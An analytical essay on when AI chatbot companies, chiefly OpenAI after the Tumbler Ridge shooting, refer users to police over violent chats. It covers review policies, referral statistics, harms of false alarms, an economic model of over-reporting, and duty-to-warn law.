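
OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

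The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her writing pointed to possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

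British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI goes further, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested this allegation. If the reviewers disagreed and the leaders settled the matter, the problem was how OpenAI judged doubtful cases. If the leaders instead overruled reviewers who had agreed on a referral, the problem was who had the authority to decide.

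The leaders may have applied their own rule correctly, since an attack eight months later isn't imminent in any ordinary sense. A test of imminence makes sense for deciding whether to send armed officers tonight, but it works badly for someone who may spend months moving toward violence.

The police also had evidence that OpenAI didn't. They had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. To use invented numbers, if the chats alone implied a 1% chance of an attack, and such a police record were 20 times as likely for a future attacker as for another user with similar chats, the two together would imply a chance of about 17%. A company should therefore be willing to refer a user at a lower probability than would justify police action. This works only if the police treat the referral as one more piece of evidence rather than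 proof, which officers often failed to do with license-plate alerts.

The province says in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "could have prevented the tragedy." It might have, but nobody can know, because the police had already intervened more than once. A call would at least have given them a new reason to check whether there were guns in the house.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's court filing, ChatGPT refused her prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites these numbers in the chatbot's defense, but a long run of refusals is also a warning, and it might have justified another review by a person.

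Outsiders may soon be able to judge the chats for themselves. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered their release on December 3, with narrow exceptions such as advice on making weapons. But unlike the reviewers in June 2025, readers will know that the user went on to commit a shooting. A fairer test would be to mix her chats with those of users who wrote similar things but harmed nobody, and see whether new reviewers could pick hers out.

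### The revised criteria

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary wrote that the company started working with mental-health, behavioral and police experts "several months ago". Reviewers no longer need a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack. Someone who writes for days about shooting classmates, but names no school or date, could now meet the criteria. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

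The policy that OpenAI published in April 2026 has four stages:

| Stage | Who or what does it | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files | A flag on a chat or an account |
| Review in context | Trained staff with limited access to user data | Dismissal, lower priority, a ban, or escalation |
| In-depth investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioral experts for difficult cases | An assessment of the overall risk |
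| Referral | OpenAI | Notice to the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible |

A ban and a referral answer different questions, so a user can lose an account without the police hearing of it, and most do.

The policy still requires an "imminent" risk but no longer requires the facts that would normally establish one. Reviewers have to infer imminence from other signs, such as how agitated the user seems or whether she mentions owning a gun. This flexibility would probably have helped in June 2025, but two reviewers can now read the same chat and disagree, much as Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed over the meaning of "serious possibility". OpenAI could measure the problem by giving several reviewers the same cases and counting how often they agree.

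A company can also alert people other than the police, such as a user's parents. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A parent can lock up a gun or call a doctor without giving anyone a police record. Because a mistake does less harm, the threshold for telling a parent can be lower, unless the user is threatening that parent.

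Other companies' practice is harder to compare. Meta says in its published rules for Facebook and Instagram that it works with police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety, a standard that doesn't mention imminence. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had banned accounts behind a hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. The intrusions had already happened and left technical traces, which makes that sort of referral easier to get right than one based on violent chats, where reviewers have to predict what a person will do.

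### What 200 referrals can't tell anyone

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without outcomes, readers can't tell what share of the referrals were right. If it was 29%, as in the earlier example of reviewed chats, about 58 of 200 referrals would concern real threats, and police would have looked into about 142 people who planned no violence. The true share could be much higher or lower.

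The total is even less useful for judging how many attackers a company missed. A company that referred 200 harmless users and overlooked every future attacker would report the same total as one that referred 200 future attackers.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support, but two examples that a company picks itself are weak evidence. One story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a man in Brazil. If the story's dates are right, police had arrested him by late June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter began, and he isn't one of the 200.

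OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful addition would be how many referrals police confirmed, closed as unfounded, or couldn't resolve. Police may not tell OpenAI what they found, and some cases will stay ambiguous because a visit from an officer can itself prevent an attack. Even so, outsiders would learn far more from this breakdown than from the total number of referrals.

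### When a referral harms the person it names

According to the report that Rijo summarizes, the man in Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer, is accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

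The accused man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and there has been no verdict. The referral may have saved a child's life, or an innocent man may have spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of what he typed.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's queries but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators were missing evidence that could have helped either side. On its own, "And what would he do next?" looks like planning, but it could be a question about a character in a story the chatbot was telling. A company that refers a user should send the full conversation, along with any signs of innocence.

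School monitoring software has a longer record. In 2025 the Associated Press investigated programs such as Gaggle, which scan students' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after classmates teased her about her tan. The software flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family says officers interrogated her, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

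In Lawrence, Kansas, the software flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The Tennessee case did so much harm because of who handled the warning. If a counselor had spoken to the girl first, the same false alarm would have led to an awkward conversation instead.

A forceful response can be warranted. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, and some of the hospitalized children may have been in real danger. But the figures don't show how many were, and being taken to a hospital by force can make a child too frightened to confide in anyone again.

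### How penalties for silence can empty reports of information

A company deciding whether to refer a user weighs the harm to other people and the penalties it could face for a mistake. The economist Előd Takáts modeled the effect of such penalties in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a study of money laundering that the International Monetary Fund published in 2007.

Banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank can be fined for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. Moderate fines encourage banks to report what they know. Very high fines make it safer to report nearly everything, so investigators can no longer tell which transactions the bank suspects. In the extreme case, they learn as little as if the bank had reported nothing.

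A simplified version applies to a chat company. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, c what a referral costs the company, and D the penalty it expects if it stays silent and the user attacks someone. The company refers the user when:

p > c/D

The rule resembles the earlier one for acting on a warning, except that it includes only the company's own costs. Harm to a wrongly accused user therefore affects the decision only if he can sue or his story drives away customers.

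Suppose the company has 11,100 flagged users. Among 100 strong cases, 30% are dangerous; among 1,000 middling ones, 3%; and among 10,000 weak ones, 0.2%. A referral costs the company 1 unit, and the police have time to investigate 100 people properly. If all referrals look alike, so that the police have to pick at random, the results are:

| Penalty for silence | Users referred | Dangerous users among them | Dangerous users police find |
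|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 60 | About 5 |
| 1,000 | 11,100 | 80 | Fewer than 1 |

The heaviest penalty makes the company report every dangerous user it has flagged, and the police find almost none of them.

The company could avoid this by ranking its referrals so that police could begin with the 100 strong cases, but only if the same penalty didn't apply to the rankings. If a court punishes a company for marking a future killer "low priority", the company will soon mark every referral urgent. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 9 would raise the cost of a referral to 10. Even at a penalty of 1,000, the company would refer only users with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, so it would not refer the 10,000 weak cases.

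### Whether the model fits AI companies

So far, OpenAI doesn't seem to be sending police many false alarms about violence. Two hundred referrals a quarter is a small number for a service of this size, and under its policy, OpenAI refers only cases that people have investigated.

Reports of child sexual abuse material fit the model better. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports from January to June 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the referrals over violence. The law penalizes companies that fail to report this material and protects those that do report it, which is the imbalance that worried Takáts. However, the material is more common than credible plans for murder and easier to recognize, so the volume alone doesn't prove that OpenAI reports too much.

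AI companies face growing pressure over violence. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge in September alone. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the suits because it left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). This pressure favors referring users to the police, because families of the dead can sue over a referral the company didn't make, while a person who got an unnecessary police visit may never learn why the officers came.

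A jury's award after a school shooting could also exceed any fine a bank would expect for one missed report. If courts decide that AI companies have a duty to warn, D could rise sharply, and under the model, a higher D lowers the threshold for referral.

But c is larger for a chat company than for a bank. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and worst thoughts, and they may stop if they expect the company to tell the police. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes people and their families. Some of that concern is self-interested, which makes it a more dependable check on excessive reporting than goodwill.

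The best evidence for Takáts's model would be a rise in referrals as the lawsuits proceed, with a shrinking share of those referrals leading police to a real threat. The loosening that OpenAI has described so far doesn't prove the model fits, because it began before the shooting and so can't have been a response to these lawsuits.

A law can have the same effect without a lawsuit. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves a principal little room to decide that a child was joking.

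### What investigators can use

US police already receive far more automated tips about child abuse than they can examine. Investigators have complained to The Guardian that social media companies' AI moderation sends them large numbers of tips they can't use. In a 2024 study of the reporting system, officers told Stanford researchers that many reports lacked basic information, and that they often couldn't tell which of two similar tips would lead to a child in danger.

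Some tips are hard to use because of the law as well as their content. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that an employee had earlier identified as child abuse. The software compared hashes, which are short codes computed from files and practically unique to each one. Google reported the attachments automatically, without anyone at the company opening them. A police investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant.

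The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the investigator's search was unconstitutional and threw out the evidence. The US Constitution's limits on searches don't apply to private companies, and police may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made. But the investigator went further than Google by looking at pictures that no one there had viewed. Appeals courts in some other parts of the country have allowed police to open files that a hash had matched, so the rule depends on where the case is heard.

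The problem is worse for material that an AI classifier has flagged as new. In Wilson's case, someone at Google had previously seen an identical image, but possibly no one has seen a new image. Officers who want to be safe then have to get a warrant just to find out whether the tip is true. That delay could matter a great deal to a child who is being abused now.

A human check before referral removes false alarms and lets the police immediately read what the company's reviewer has read. OpenAI's policy includes this check for violent chats. If a company replaced its reviewers with a second AI model, courts would have to decide whether the model's reading counts as a human reviewer's would, and the *Wilson* ruling suggests that some would decide it doesn't.

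OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for changes to state laws and company practice so that investigators can act on reports sooner. In November 2026, the company also announced support for the people who handle these reports. Even a simple statement of whether a person had viewed the file, and which parts, would help officers.

### What the law requires

No general US law requires an AI company to tell the police that a user may become violent. The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may reveal about their users' messages, but it allows them to disclose information to the government if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

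The act may not cover chatbots. In the December ruling on Van Rootselaar's chats, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. That ruling was about sealing court documents, so it doesn't settle the question. But if other courts agree, the act won't prevent a company from warning the police.

Child abuse material is different because federal law requires providers to report it once they know of it. A large company that knowingly fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material. This limit also protects the evidence, because if the government forced companies to search, courts could treat them as government agents and apply the constitutional rules on searches to them.

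California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers events such as a model escaping its developer's control and hurting someone, but it would not normally cover a user planning a shooting.

Canada likewise requires internet services to report child abuse material, and its federal privacy law lets companies disclose personal information without consent when someone's life, health or security is under threat. Neither rule required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025.

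A bill introduced in June 2026 would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) page. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reported that companies behind chatbots would have to act "responsibly" and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness will depend on the details. A crisis protocol could mean calling the police or only having the chatbot display a helpline number. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted.

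The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### Privacy against a duty to warn

The closest precedent for a duty to warn comes from therapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

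OpenAI argues that it lacks a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which arises when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company made this argument in its motion to dismiss those lawsuits, a fuller version of which became public on December 7. OpenAI has taken a similar position over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

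This argument is strong for ordinary chats. A therapist knows her patient, is trained to assess him, and sees a few dozen people a week. A company can't know hundreds of millions of users that way, and most of what its software flags is harmless. But the argument is much weaker for Van Rootselaar's account, because OpenAI had looked closely at her. The Journal reported that about a dozen people had discussed her, and that some of them believed she might hurt someone.

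The main argument against referral is privacy. A person who is thinking about violence may tell a chatbot before telling anyone else, and a reply that calms him down or persuades him to see a doctor could prevent an attack. If he expects a police visit, he may say nothing or use another chatbot. OpenAI says that after a series of cautious replies in the fall of 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the company. If a person switches to a model running on his own computer, no company will be able to warn anyone.

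Police contact is also riskier for some people than for others. Officers may arrive armed at the home of a person in a mental-health crisis, and in some countries the government could use referrals to pursue its critics. Before giving the police a name, a company with users in many countries needs to ask what the local police will do with it.

These objections are strongest against a duty to monitor everyone or to report every violent remark. They are less persuasive against a narrow duty that begins only when trained reviewers have read the chats and concluded that a user poses a serious and credible danger to others. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, and staying silent protects the user only from the consequences. The duty shouldn't require the danger to be imminent, because Van Rootselaar's case probably wouldn't have met that standard in June 2025.

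If even a narrow duty begins only when a human reviewer reaches a conclusion, a company can avoid it by reviewing fewer chats or discouraging reviewers from writing down their conclusions. Large damages after an attack would make companies more tempted to do this, or lead to the flood of reports that Takáts described. A regulator could instead inspect a random sample of reviewed cases every year, including ones the company dismissed, and penalize careless handling whether or not anyone was hurt. The company would then have a reason to judge each case well, since it could be penalized as easily for recklessly referring a case as for recklessly failing to refer one.
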